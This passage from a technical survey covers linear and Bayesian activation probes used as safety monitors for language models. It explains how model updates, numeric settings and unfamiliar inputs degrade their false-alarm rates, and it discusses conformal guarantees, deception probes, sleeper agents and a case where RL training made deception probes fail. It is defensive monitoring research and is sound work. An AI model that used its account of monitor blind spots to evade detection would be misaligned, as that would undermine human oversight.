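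The FPR at least doubled in 10 of the 18 results and at least halved in one. Eight of those ten came from a group of nine results in which nearly all the updates turned a base model into a chat model. The other two came from the second group, where most of the models were already chat models before the update. Shire and Kim also formatted the prompts differently in the two groups, so the kind of update may not explain the difference.

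None of the 18 probes was stale by Duan's criteria. Shire and Kim tested each probe at its best layer, and at other layers the AUROC fell by as much as 0.106. But even their own LoRA adapters lowered the AUROC at the best layer by a median of only about 0.009, a quarter of the drop Duan measured. They couldn't tell whether the models, data, task or amount of training explained the difference.

### How a shift in the scores changes the FPR

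Suppose the scores of harmless prompts (the values of z) follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The FPR at threshold T is then

FPR = 1 − Φ((T − μ) / σ),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. For an FPR of 1%, the threshold must be 2.33 standard deviations above the mean. If an update raises the mean by 1.3 standard deviations and leaves the spread unchanged, the threshold is only 1.03 above the new mean, and 1 − Φ(1.03) is 15%.

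| Shift of the mean, in old standard deviations | New spread ÷ old spread | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1% |
| +0.5 | 1 | 3.4% |
| +1.3 | 1 | 15% |
| 0 | 1.5 | 6% |
| +0.5 | 1.5 | 11% |
| −0.5 | 1 | 0.2% |

The same shift would explain why the monitor caught more harmful prompts after the Mistral update. If the harmful prompts' scores follow a bell curve of the same width, placed to give an AUROC of 0.917, raising every score by 1.3 standard deviations lifts the TPR from 36% to 82% without changing the AUROC. This is close to the measured rise from 40% to 79%.

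Shire and Kim's two-moment model applies this idea without assuming a bell curve. It takes the actual scores from before the update and moves and stretches them to match the new mean and spread:

new score = μ₁ + (old score − μ₀) × σ₁ / σ₀.

The model's FPR is the share of these new scores at or above T. Suppose harmless scores have a mean of −3 and a standard deviation of 1.5, as in the role-play example, and the threshold is 0.49. If the update changes the mean to −2 and the standard deviation to 1.8, an old score of 0 becomes −2 + 3 × 1.2 = 1.6 and now raises an alarm.

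Shire and Kim committed to their predictions about the model's accuracy on the second group of updates before they had any test scores. The model's estimate of the change in FPR was within a factor of 1.5 of the true change in 57 of 63 tests. Many of those were easy because the FPR had hardly changed. In the 22 tests where the FPR had changed by more than a factor of 1.5, the model's estimate was that close in 17, while a version that ignored the change in spread was that close in only 9. The model needs the mean and spread of the new scores, so it can explain a change in FPR after the update but can't forecast one.

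An update can move activations a long way but only slightly along w, the probe's direction. Shire and Kim used adapters to fine-tune Mistral-7B on ordinary instructions from Alpaca and, separately, on a safety dataset. They measured how far each had moved the average harmless activation after 25 training steps, with each of its 4,096 numbers measured in standard deviations. The average moved by 29 for Alpaca and 51 for the safety data, both within 3° of a right angle to w. The movement along w was close to zero for Alpaca, but for the safety data it was still about 2, or 4% of the total distance.

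The false alarms followed the same pattern. At the worst layer, the FPR was 21 times its target after the safety fine-tune and 1.6 times its target after the ordinary one. Shire and Kim interpret this as safety training moving harmless prompts towards the side the probe classifies as harmful, though they trained each adapter only once.

### Checking the monitor after an update

An operator can detect most of these failures without labelling anything new if they kept the harmless prompts they used to set the threshold. They run the prompts through the updated model, calculate the mean and standard deviation of the scores, and use the bell-curve formula to estimate the FPR. In the example above, the threshold of 0.49 is 1.38 standard deviations above the new mean, so the estimated FPR is about 8%. Shire and Kim's check raises a warning if the estimate has at least doubled or halved.

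They compared this check with three others on 156 combinations of update, dataset and layer from the first group. They counted a monitor as damaged if its true FPR had at least doubled or halved:

| Check | Damaged monitors flagged | Undamaged monitors cleared |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC fell by at least 0.05 or is below 0.70 | 1.9% | 100% |
| FPR estimated from the mean and spread | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| FPR counted directly on the stored prompts | 93.6% | 88.6% |
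| Any detectable change in the scores (Kolmogorov–Smirnov test) | 96.6% | 54.3% |

The AUROC rule, which Shire and Kim built from Duan's criteria, needs labelled prompts from both classes and still misses nearly all of the damaged monitors. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test flags slightly more of them than the estimated FPR does, but it also flags almost half of the undamaged monitors.

Counting the prompts above the threshold works about as well as the formula and doesn't assume a bell curve. But with 1,000 stored prompts and a 1% target, the count starts at about ten, so chance can change it considerably, whereas the formula uses all 1,000 scores.

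About two thirds of the monitors in this comparison were damaged. If only one in ten were, about half of the warnings from the estimated FPR would be false. That would be tolerable, because a false warning requires little more than rechecking the threshold.

These checks are needed even if the probe remains confident. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) simulated model updates by adding small disturbances to a safety classifier's inputs. The classifier's AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.50 (chance), while its average confidence fell by only 14%.

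Duan shows that an operator can also decide which probes to check first by using a predictor based on facts such as the kind of update and the layer. On kinds of update, models or properties that the predictor had not seen in training, its predictions had a rank correlation of about 0.7 with the actual changes in AUROC. The operator still has to measure the actual changes.

### Re-setting the threshold

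To reset the threshold, the operator scores the same stored prompts with the old probe on the updated model and picks the lowest threshold that no more than 1% of them reach. With 1,000 prompts and no ties, that is the tenth-highest score. In the nine results from the first group, this brought the average FPR back to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. Guaranteeing that the FPR stays within a limit, rather than meeting the target on average, takes more care with sample size. The stored prompts also have to resemble current traffic, since new kinds of input can shift the scores too.

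A new threshold restores the FPR but not necessarily the TPR, which depends on how well the old probe ranks prompts on the new model. After the Mistral update, the monitor caught 79% of harmful prompts, but only because it was flagging 15% of harmless ones. With the threshold re-set, it caught 35%, down from 40% before the update. On the second dataset, the TPR fell from 71% to 63%. In the other seven results, it stayed about the same or rose. An operator can't tell from harmless prompts alone whether the TPR has changed, and needs labelled examples of the bad behaviour to measure it.

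Live traffic is a poor replacement for the stored prompts because some of it may be harmful. Shire and Kim tried choosing the new threshold so that it flagged the same share of traffic as before. When the share of harmful prompts rose from 1% to 5% in the meantime, the method treated the extra alarms as an effect of the update and raised the threshold too far, which reduced the TPR to between 21% and 32%. Tampering with the stored prompts or the update can also undermine these checks and repairs, so the prompts need protection.

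Duan's preferred repair changes the activations instead of the threshold. It uses unlabelled prompts run through both models to fit a map from the updated model's activations to the old model's. In a smaller set of tests, this repaired all 111 probes that needed it, but Duan counted a repair as successful if the probe regained half of its lost AUROC or reached an AUROC above 0.70. Shire and Kim tried two maps of this kind on their first group. The FPR was still more than a factor of 1.5 from its target in all nine results with one map and in six with the other, so an operator who uses this repair still has to check the threshold.

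Another option is to build the probe on measurements that change less between models. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) describes each activation by its angles to the activations of several hundred fixed example texts. Probes built this way held up better than standard ones after the monitored model was fine-tuned, and often worked on entirely different models. For example, probes for unsafe responses had an average AUROC of 0.95 on the models they were trained on and 0.86 on others. Performance fell more when measured at a false positive rate of 10%, so a probe that transfers well by AUROC may still make a worse monitor.

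All of this threshold evidence comes from probes for harmful prompts. For deception probes, an update may do more than shift the scores. *The Probe Went Silent*, a post by the pseudonymous blogger bigsnarfdude (2026), cites a result from FAR.AI's *Obfuscation Atlas*. After ordinary reinforcement learning on coding tasks, with no reward for evading a detector, the AUROC of deception probes outside the coding domain reportedly fell from 0.991 to 0.376. Changing the threshold would not fix a probe that ranks examples worse than chance. Training can also change a model's beliefs, which would make some of the old labels wrong.

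### Same weights, different arithmetic

Activations can change slightly even when the model's weights don't, because computers round numbers differently depending on the numerical format, the hardware and how many prompts they process together. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) measured this effect in three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The probes detected positive film reviews or spam, which is easier than detecting deception.

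Changing the number format or the batch size (the number of prompts processed together) had a negligible effect on probes that read the end of the prompt. It changed 0.076% of their verdicts and moved accuracy by at most 0.47 percentage points. With 32-bit numbers, changing only the batch size changed no verdicts.

Probes that read the model's response were less stable. By the twentieth generated token, 2.8% of verdicts differed between two runs, mostly because the runs had produced different text. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, changing the batch size altered the first generated token for 2.1% of prompts, and by the twentieth token a quarter of the responses had a different token at that position. Verdicts changed in 12.9% of cases where the text had diverged and 0.15% of cases where it appeared to be the same.

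These changes were balanced between the two classes, so they hardly affected the overall error rates. The AUROC moved by at most 0.05 percentage points, and the TPR at a 1% FPR by at most 0.34. A model update, by contrast, can shift all the scores in one direction.

Khatri sometimes changed the graphics processor together with the number format, so the study can't isolate the effect of the processor. Shire and Kim isolated it for one model by running the same Mistral weights on two types of processor. The activations were identical at only 1 of 17 layers, but the FPR changed by less than 0.3% of its value at every layer.

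In float16, which can't represent values above 65,504, Gemma-3-4B's activations overflowed at three of the four layers that Khatri recorded, so a probe at those layers had no valid input. An operator should therefore check for invalid values before applying any threshold. For monitors that read responses, Khatri recommends either making text generation independent of batch size or passing the finished text through the model again under fixed settings before scoring it.

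## Can a Bayesian probe tell when it does not know?

Checking stored prompts can show an operator that a monitor has gone wrong on average, but not whether it can judge a particular response. A Bayesian probe is meant to flag the individual responses it cannot judge. An ordinary probe keeps only the weights that fit its training data best, while a Bayesian probe keeps the whole range of weights that fit reasonably well. If all of these weights give a response a similar score, the training data were enough to determine that score. If the scores differ, the uncertainty is epistemic, which means that the probe lacks relevant data.

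Making a probe Bayesian stops it from giving near-certain predictions on inputs far from its training data. It doesn't show whether the probe has learned the wrong cue, and nobody appears to have published a test of Bayesian probes on deception.

### From one set of weights to many

To shorten the formulas, add a 1 to the end of every activation h, so that the constant b becomes one more weight and z = w·h. The calculation starts with a prior, which is a distribution for the weights before any data come in. The usual choice is a bell curve for each weight, with mean 0 and variance 1/α. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the probability of the training labels given the weights. In logarithms,

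log p(w | data) = −(cross-entropy loss) − (α/2)|w|² + constant.

Ordinary logistic regression with a penalty on large weights maximises this quantity, so the most probable weights, ŵ, are the ones an ordinary probe already uses.

The full distribution has no simple formula. The Laplace approximation replaces it with a bell curve that is centred on ŵ and has the same curvature there. The curvature is

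A = αI + p₁(1 − p₁)h₁h₁ᵀ + p₂(1 − p₂)h₂h₂ᵀ + …

with one term for each training example, where p is the example's score and I is the identity matrix. The covariance of the weights is Σ = A⁻¹. Every training example adds curvature along its own activation, which reduces the variance in that direction. An example that scores 0.5 adds about 25 times as much as the same example would if it scored 0.99.

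For a new activation h, z then also follows a bell curve, with

mean μ = ŵ·h  and  variance v = hᵀΣh.

*Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (2026), a benchmark for Bayesian fine-tuning, describes the same calculation for a model's own outputs, using a matrix of derivatives instead of h.

The last step is to average the logistic function over the possible values of z. The logistic curve is close to a stretched version of Φ, the cumulative bell curve, and averaging Φ over a bell curve gives another Φ. The result is

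probability ≈ σ(μ / √(1 + πv/8)).

If the mean is 4, the probability depends on the variance as follows:

| Variance of z | Probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.92 |
| 25 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 0.65 |

With a variance of 25, the standard deviation is 5, so z = 0 is only 0.8 standard deviations below the mean. About 21% of the plausible weight vectors would classify the response as honest.

The adjustment moves a probability towards 0.5 but never past it. Its size differs between responses, so unlike Platt scaling it can change their ranking. If it lowers a response's probability from 0.98 to 0.77, a monitor with a threshold of 0.8 no longer flags that response, so the adjustment would make unfamiliar lies easier to miss. A monitor should therefore keep μ and v as separate numbers and treat a large v as a reason to abstain, not as a sign of honesty.

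Computing hᵀΣh adds only about 0.1% to the computation Llama-3.3-70B already does per token. Σ has about 67 million entries, so the calculation takes about 134 million operations per token, thousands of times as many as the simplest probe needs.

### What happens far from the training data?

The toy probe from earlier, with w = (1.5, −1.0, 0.5) and b = −1.0, gave the activation (2.0, 0.5, 1.0) a score of 0.88. Adding (20, 30, 0) to the activation didn't change the score. Suppose the three weights and the bias have independent posteriors, each with variance 0.04. For the original activation, v = 0.04 × (4 + 0.25 + 1 + 1) = 0.25 and the probability is 0.87. After the addition, v is about 57 and the probability drops to 0.60, even though μ is still 2.

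Moving along the probe's direction is different, because μ grows too. If we multiply an activation by a large number t and ignore the constant, μ grows in proportion to t and v in proportion to t², so the probability levels off at σ(μ / √(πv/8)), where μ and v are the original values. For example, if an activation has a mean of 4 and a variance of 25, one ten times as long has a mean of 40 and a variance of 2,500. An ordinary probe's score would be 1 to sixteen decimal places. The Bayesian probability is 0.78 and stays there if we scale the activation further.

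*Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) analyses this problem in a common kind of neural network. With a single set of weights, ReLU networks can become arbitrarily confident far from their training data. Using a Gaussian distribution over the weights fixes this, and so does an approximation that needs less compute. The results support applying the method to the last layer alone, the part of a network most like a linear probe.

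The ceiling can still be very high. With a starting variance of 0.25 instead of 25, the probability would have levelled off at 0.999997.

### Gaussian process probes

*Gaussian Process Probes (GPP) for Uncertainty-Aware Probing* (Wang, Ku and colleagues, 2023) introduces a probe that gives separate numbers for lack of knowledge and ambiguity. It uses a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any set of inputs follow a joint normal distribution. A formula called the kernel sets how strongly the values at two inputs are related, so a label for one activation is also evidence about similar ones.

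The prior on g, the unknown probability that an activation's label is positive, is a Beta(ε, ε) distribution. If ε is 1, every value of g is equally plausible. A smaller ε makes values near 0 and 1 more plausible, which suits properties with clear-cut labels, and a larger ε makes values near 0.5 more plausible. Wang and colleagues set ε to 0.1 in their tests.

Each labelled example adds a fixed amount, here 5, to one of the two parameters. A positive label changes Beta(0.1, 0.1), with a mean of 0.5, into Beta(5.1, 0.1), with a mean of 0.98. A negative label for the same activation would then give Beta(5.1, 5.1), with a mean of 0.5 again. Although the mean is the same before any labels and after two conflicting ones, g is probably close to either 0 or 1 in the first case and probably close to 0.5 in the second.

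One example is little evidence for a jump to 0.98. Grefsrud and colleagues show that the estimate depends heavily on the prior, since with a flat prior and each example counted once, it is only two thirds after one positive example.

To extend this to activations without labels, the method writes g as σ(f) and approximates the distribution of f by a Gaussian process, whose update has an exact formula. The kernel is

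k(a, a′) = log(1 + 1/ε) × cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the two activations, each with a 1 added at the end. A label therefore says most about activations that point in the same direction and nothing about those at right angles. This is equivalent to a Bayesian linear probe on activations rescaled to the same length. It has an odd consequence: an activation pointing the opposite way from a training example also counts as familiar, because a linear function known at one is known at the other.

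The probe returns three numbers. The first is the average of g, which serves as the probability. The second, "episteme", is the negative entropy of the distribution of g, and is higher the more tightly the data constrain g. The third, "alea", is the entropy that the label would still have on average if g were known, and is at most 0.69. Wang and colleagues illustrate high alea with the question of whether an olive is a fruit, which is fuzzy because people disagree about it. They illustrate low episteme with "blicket", an invented word for something seen only once, an olive in a martini glass.

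| Question | Probability of yes | Episteme | Alea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is an olive a fruit? | 57% | 2.3 | 0.63 |
| Is an olive on a tree a blicket? | 91% | 0.49 | 0.22 |

Anyone who saw only the probabilities would think the probe was surer about the blicket, when it actually knew much less about it.

All tests of the method used vision models. On computer-drawn shapes, the probe ranked images about as well as an ordinary linear probe and learned colour concepts from as few as ten examples. Wang and colleagues also made labels ambiguous by randomly switching some positives to negatives. When the true probability was 0.5, the probe's predictions centred on 0.5 once it had enough examples. A group of 100 ordinary probes, each trained on a random resample of the data, instead gave extreme probabilities with eight or more examples.

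The probe also matched the best standard methods at recognising unfamiliar images, but those images were pure random noise. This is weak evidence that a monitor could recognise unfamiliar inputs, because an agent's log in a new format is much closer to the training data than noise is to a photograph.

A later comparison also raises doubts about calibration. *Activation-Space Uncertainty Quantification for Pretrained Networks* (Bergna, Depeweg and colleagues, 2026) tested Gaussian process probes on two image sets with ten classes each. The probes had an ECE of 0.784 on handwritten digits and 0.692 on pictures of clothes, compared with 0.005 and 0.007 for the original networks. Accuracy on the digits was 97.8%, so an ECE of 0.784 implies that the probe's average confidence was only about 19%.

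### Uncertainty between layers and inside them

Bayesian methods can also model the network that a probe reads. *Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?* (Dakhmouche, Letellier and Gorji, October 2025) fitted Bayesian linear models that predict each layer's activations from the previous layer's. The paper fitted one set of models on questions that the language model had answered correctly and another on questions it had answered wrongly. For a new question, the paper calculated how well each set explained the activations, then used the results in a logistic regression to predict whether the answer was right.

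They tested this on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark. The baseline was the probability that the language model itself gave to its answer, and each of the other methods included that probability as an input. These are the best AUROCs for each kind of method:

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Ministral-8B | SmolLM3-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own probability | 0.809 | 0.650 | 0.791 | 0.743 |
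| Plus raw activations | 0.811 | 0.829 | 0.795 | 0.769 |
| Plus Bayesian linear models | 0.812 | 0.829 | 0.796 | 0.770 |
| Plus simple non-Bayesian models | 0.812 | 0.830 | 0.797 | 0.773 |

The Bayesian version significantly beat the baseline on three of the four models. But so did simple non-Bayesian versions, which Dakhmouche and colleagues call surprising, and so did the raw activations. The gain came from reading the activations, and the Bayesian step added almost nothing. The final logistic regression also has a single set of weights, as usual, so its score doesn't reflect the underlying models' uncertainty. All the test questions came from MMLU, so the experiment can't show whether the method would detect unfamiliar input.

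Bergna and colleagues' own method, published in February 2026, puts the uncertainty inside the network. It replaces the fixed function that each neuron applies to its input with a Gaussian process. The mean of this process is exactly the original function, so the network's predictions stay the same. The variance is small near inputs that the neuron received during training and grows with distance from them. Further formulas propagate the variance to the output in a single pass. To reduce computation, the method compresses the stored inputs into a smaller set of representative points and uses only the 50 nearest.

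Bergna and colleagues tried the method on Llama-3.2-3B. They stored about 12 million neuron inputs from Wikipedia text and tested whether the resulting uncertainty could distinguish new Wikipedia text from general web text. With at least about 1,000 representative points, the method did better than temperature scaling of the model's outputs, even though they had used the test answers to choose the best temperature.

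A last-layer Laplace approximation did no better than chance in this test. The estimated curvature was close to zero, which leaves the posterior almost the same as the prior. A probe that separates its training examples almost perfectly could fail in the same way, because every p(1 − p) is then close to zero and the data hardly reduce the variance in any direction.

### Ensembles and distances

Training several probes and measuring how much they disagree is easier than calculating a posterior. Each probe in the ensemble can be trained on a different random resample of the data or, if the probes are neural networks, from different starting weights. An operator should compare the probes' values of z, not their scores. For one response, three probes might produce z values of 3, 4 and 5, which correspond to scores of 0.95, 0.98 and 0.99. For a response far from the training data, the z values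 might be 30, 40 and 50. They differ by ten times as much, but all three scores round to 1.

The same thing happened in Grefsrud and colleagues' tests, where the probabilities predicted by a neural-network ensemble had almost no spread far from the training points. A Gaussian process was more uncertain there. In an extra experiment where the two classes had identical distributions, only a model of the data distribution showed high uncertainty far from the training points, and even the Gaussian process did not.

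Another approach ignores the probe and asks how unusual the activation is. If the training activations have mean m and covariance C, the Mahalanobis distance of a new activation h is

D(h) = √((h − m)ᵀC⁻¹(h − m)).

Mahalanobis distance measures how far an activation is from the training mean, in standard deviations along each direction. Suppose the training activations have a standard deviation of 1 in one direction and 10 in another, with no correlation between them. A shift of 5 from the mean gives a distance of 5 in the first direction but only 0.5 in the second.

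An activation can have thousands of dimensions, often more than there are training examples, and C then has no inverse. *TrajGuard* (2026), a jailbreak detector, therefore keeps only the main directions of variation and adjusts the covariance to stabilize it. It calculates separate distances to typical benign activations and to malicious ones. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a simpler distance that divides each dimension by its standard deviation and ignores correlations. It applies this distance to the change between one layer and the next, and abstains if the combined result is above a threshold.

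The Mahalanobis distance and the Bayesian variance v are closely related, since both grow in directions where the training data varied little. The distance weights all training examples equally, while v gives more weight to those near the probe's boundary.

### Which probes survive a growing shift?

The broadest comparison of probe families comes from Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*. They trained more than 2,000 probes to predict whether a language model's answer is correct, using a test suite called ProbeDrift that moves the training data further and further from the test data. The measure is the prediction-rejection ratio. It is 1 if a method rejects wrong answers in the ideal order and 0 if it does no better than chance. The results for short answers from Llama-3.1-8B were:

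| Method | Same dataset | Mixed datasets without the test one | One other dataset, same task | Several datasets, different task | One dataset, different task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small neural network, middle layer | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Transformer on attention patterns | 0.63 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Probe on Mahalanobis distances | 0.30 | 0.35 | −0.15 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
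| Model's own probability, no probe | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Neural network backed by the model's own probability | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The small neural network and the attention-based probe performed equally well on familiar data but very differently on nearly all other data. Building the probe from distances didn't make it robust either. On Gemma-2-9B, a variant of the distance method did better than the neural network in two of the four shifted settings, so the ranking of probe families isn't consistent. Stacey and colleagues found that robustness depended more on the choice of layer than on using a newer architecture, and that middle layers were the most robust. Linear probes could be substantially less robust than the others, depending on how they were trained. The study didn't include ensembles.

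The information about correctness was still in the activations after a shift, because linear probes could recover it when trained and tested on each dataset separately. However, the relation between activations and correctness had changed.

The method in the last row of the table makes the most practical use of an unfamiliarity signal. It relies on the probe for familiar inputs and moves towards the model's own probability as the Mahalanobis distance grows. Under the three largest shifts, it scored the same as the model's own probability. The distance correctly indicated when to stop using the probe, but the performance came from the model's own probability. For long answers, that probability was no better than chance, and the combined method scored between −0.01 and 0.03 in the shifted settings. The method also has to rank a whole test set before it can score any single case, so a live monitor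 couldn't use it unchanged.

A monitor can also use distance to make a score less confident instead of replacing it. In *Anomaly-Informed Confidence Calibration for Vision-Based Safety Prediction*, Mao, Wu and colleagues (2026) predicted whether a small self-driving car would stay on its track, and raised the temperature in temperature scaling when the camera images or the car's behaviour looked abnormal. Under disturbances such as darkness and steering faults, this gave an average ECE of 0.116, compared with 0.184 for the best alternative. They fitted the correction on artificially altered images, so it relies on other disturbances distorting confidence in much the same way. Deception monitors would need a similar collection of disturbed examples with reliable labels.

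### How a Bayesian probe can be confidently wrong

Posterior variance is large only in directions that the training data did little to constrain. If a misleading cue was present throughout training, the data appear to determine its weight, so the posterior variance for that weight is small.

Suppose a lie sets one number in the activation to 1 and an honest response sets it to −1. Theatrical style sets another number to 5, and plain style sets it to −5. Among 100 training examples, the 50 lies are all theatrical and the 50 honest responses are all plain. The labels can't show which number matters, but the prior prefers small weights. The most probable solution therefore relies mainly on style, which separates the classes with less weight because its numbers are larger. Here is how the probe judges an honest theatrical response, with activation (−1, 5), under three priors:

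| Prior standard deviation of each weight | Ordinary score, honest theatrical response | Bayesian probability, same response | Bayesian probability, lie like those in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 0.996 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| 3.2 | 0.999 | 0.81 | 0.91 |

With the first two priors, the Bayesian probe assigns about the same probability of deception to the false alarm as to a real lie. A wider prior increases uncertainty about both. If the two cues had been equally large, the probe would have weighted them equally and given the honest theatrical response an appropriately uncertain score of exactly 0.5. Whether the Bayesian calculation exposes a confounded cue can therefore depend on how large two signals happen to be in the activation.

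Real probes depend on the prior even more. A training set of 800 examples can reduce the variance in at most 800 directions. An activation with 8,192 numbers has more than 7,000 others, where the variance is still the 1/α that the developer chose. *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (2026), a study of priors for small datasets, describes a way to choose α from the training data. For a prior centred on zero, it repeats the update

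α = γ / |ŵ|²,  where γ = (number of weights) − α × (sum of the weights' variances),

and refits the probe each time. Here γ counts roughly how many directions the data have determined. The method is approximate, and it can't show that α is right for directions in which the training activations never varied.

*On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* (D'Angelo and Henning, 2021) explains why even an exact posterior may not flag unfamiliar inputs. If only two rules are possible and they disagree everywhere, a few observations from one small region show which is right, and all uncertainty disappears, even in places with no data. A linear probe is similarly limited to rules in which one direction marks deception in every setting. If deception looks different in agents' logs, the posterior can be narrow and wrong because the true rule was not among the options.

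D'Angelo and Henning also found that common network designs imply priors whose uncertainty doesn't reflect where the training data are. They argue that prior assumptions that help a model generalise can also make it too confident on unfamiliar inputs. A probe that is useful in new settings has to be confident in at least some of them.

The posterior also doesn't account for uncertainty about the choice of training set. In the experiments by Natarajan and colleagues, a deception probe's performance depended mostly on the instructions used to elicit its training examples. Resampling examples from one set of instructions can't reveal that dependence, because every member of the ensemble is trained on examples elicited by those instructions. Probes trained on different instructions would be more likely to disagree on inputs where the choice of instructions affects the result.

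### Unfamiliar is not the same as deceptive

Even a perfect measure of unfamiliarity wouldn't detect lies. A harmless log in a new format may be unfamiliar, and a lie in an ordinary customer-service conversation may produce typical activations. Suppose a million responses contain 100 lies, and 2% of responses are unfamiliar. If lies are no more likely to be unfamiliar than honest responses, reviewing all 20,000 unfamiliar responses would find about two of the lies.

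Researchers hope that bad behaviour produces unusual activations. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested this on models trained to answer correctly when the prompt contained one kind of name and to use a faulty rule when it contained another. They trained the detectors only on easy questions that the model had answered in its normal mode, then tested whether the detectors could flag the faulty mode on harder questions.

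On average the detectors beat chance, but none worked across all models and tasks. For Llama-3.1-8B, average AUROCs on tasks other than arithmetic were all below 0.8, and many were near 0.5. An earlier version of the test used only two names, "Alice" and "Bob", so a detector could succeed by recognising that a prompt didn't mention Alice. With 16 names of each kind, the Mahalanobis detector improved on only one dataset and often did much worse. Part of the earlier success apparently came from detecting an unfamiliar name rather than unfamiliar reasoning.

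These models were using faulty rules, with no intent to deceive. A detector inspired by Anthropic's defection probes was also much less accurate on them than the original probes were on the sleeper agents, so results from one kind of model organism may not apply to another.

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of a Bayesian probe on deception data, whether with a Laplace approximation or a Gaussian process. Hollinsworth and colleagues review and build more flexible probes that combine tokens and layers in new ways, but none keeps a distribution over its weights. The evidence for Bayesian probes comes from images and from predicting whether answers are correct, where labels are plentiful and nobody has to establish what the model believes.

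## What do conformal methods guarantee for a monitor?

Conformal methods limit how often a monitor makes a particular kind of mistake, using only the rank of a new case's score among the scores of stored cases. The limit holds even if the probe is badly calibrated or nearly useless, provided the new case is statistically like the stored ones. Unlike a Bayesian probe's uncertainty, it doesn't depend on a prior or on the assumption that one linear rule fits every setting.

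### The rank argument

Vladimir Vovk and colleagues began developing conformal prediction in the 1990s. In the most common version, split conformal prediction, the developer trains the probe on one part of the labelled data and keeps the rest for calibration.

Suppose the calibration set has 99 honest responses, and the monitor scores a new response that is also honest. If the new response is exchangeable with the other 99, it is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 scores (ignoring ties), so it has a 5% chance of being among the five highest. The conformal p-value expresses this rank as a fraction:

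p = (1 + number of calibration scores at or above the new score) / (n + 1),

where n is the number of calibration cases. If two calibration scores are at or above the new one, p = 3/100 = 0.03.

A monitor that raises an alarm whenever p is 0.05 or less therefore has a false positive rate (FPR) of at most 5%. In this example, the rule is the same as setting an ordinary threshold at the fifth-highest calibration score and raising an alarm for any score above it. Ties can only raise p, so they cannot push the FPR above 5%.

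The short proof of the conformal guarantee in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) assumes only that the scores are exchangeable. A probe that outputs random numbers would therefore also meet a 5% target for the false positive rate, but its true positive rate would be 5% too.

A p-value of 0.03 means that at most 3% of honest responses would get a p-value that low. It doesn't mean that the response has a 3% chance of being honest. The probability of deception also depends on the base rate of deception and on how often deceptive responses get p-values that low.

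Exchangeability applies to whole cases, so the operator has to decide what counts as a case. Turns in a conversation are not exchangeable, because an attacker changes tactics between them. But Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem (2026), in *Conf-Guard*, point out that whole conversations can be, for example if the attackers in calibration and in deployment are drawn at random from the same pool.

### One p-value for each class

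If it also has labelled lies, the monitor can calculate a second p-value, which measures how unusual the score would be for a deceptive response. For this p-value, the monitor counts the deceptive calibration scores at or below the new score, because a low score would be unusual for a lie. It then rejects each label whose p-value is 0.05 or less. The remaining labels form a prediction set, and the set's coverage is the probability that it contains the true label.

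Here are four responses, with 99 honest and 99 deceptive calibration cases:

| Honest scores at or above | Deceptive scores at or below | p if honest | p if deceptive | Surviving labels | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60 | 0.03 | 0.61 | Deceptive | Alarm |
| 70 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.02 | Honest | Pass |
| 20 | 11 | 0.21 | 0.12 | Both | Escalate as ambiguous |
| 1 | 3 | 0.02 | 0.04 | Neither | Escalate as unlike either class |

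The monitor rules out a response's true label at most 5% of the time, whether the response is honest or deceptive. This limit holds at any base rate of deception, because the monitor computes each label's p-value from examples of that class alone. If it pooled the classes instead, and fewer than 5% of responses were deceptive, it could reach 95% coverage by calling every response honest.

Conformal methods don't limit how many cases the monitor escalates. If the probe output random numbers, both labels would stay in the prediction set about 90% of the time. Toccaceli, Nouretdinov and Gammerman (2016), in *Conformal Predictors for Compound Activity Prediction*, found a similar problem with a classifier that worked. They screened chemicals for a biological effect that only 1.2% of them had, with an error limit of 1% for each class. Of every 10,000 chemicals, one version of their method left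 8,812 ambiguous. The labels it gave the other 12% were useful. It labelled 142 chemicals as active, of which 48 were, and 1,046 as inactive, of which only one was active.

The "neither" outcome is less informative than it sounds if both p-values come from one probe score. Scores in the middle keep both labels when the classes overlap and exclude both when there is a wide gap between the classes. The same probe can't produce both outcomes at one error limit, so the last row of the table must come from a different probe than the third. An extremely high score always counts as deceptive, however unfamiliar the activation is.

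Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, show the consequence for probes that detect whether a statement is true. When given statements about invented places, such as the claim that the city of Staakess is in Marbate, a conformal probe with a single direction confidently classified them as true or false. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad instead train three probes, one each for true, false and neither, which requires labelled examples of "neither". A developer could also replace the probe's score with the activation's distance from each class, since the rank argument works for any measure fixed in advance.

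### Limiting other kinds of loss

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extend the rank argument from yes-or-no errors to losses of any size, such as the share of an agent's harmless steps that a monitor interrupts. The operator picks the lowest threshold T for which

[n / (n + 1)] × R(T) + B / (n + 1) ≤ α.

Here R(T) is the average loss on the n calibration cases at that threshold, B is the largest possible loss on one case, and α is the limit. For false alarms, the loss is 1 if a harmless case triggers an alarm and 0 otherwise, so B = 1 and the condition becomes

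(false alarms on the calibration set + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

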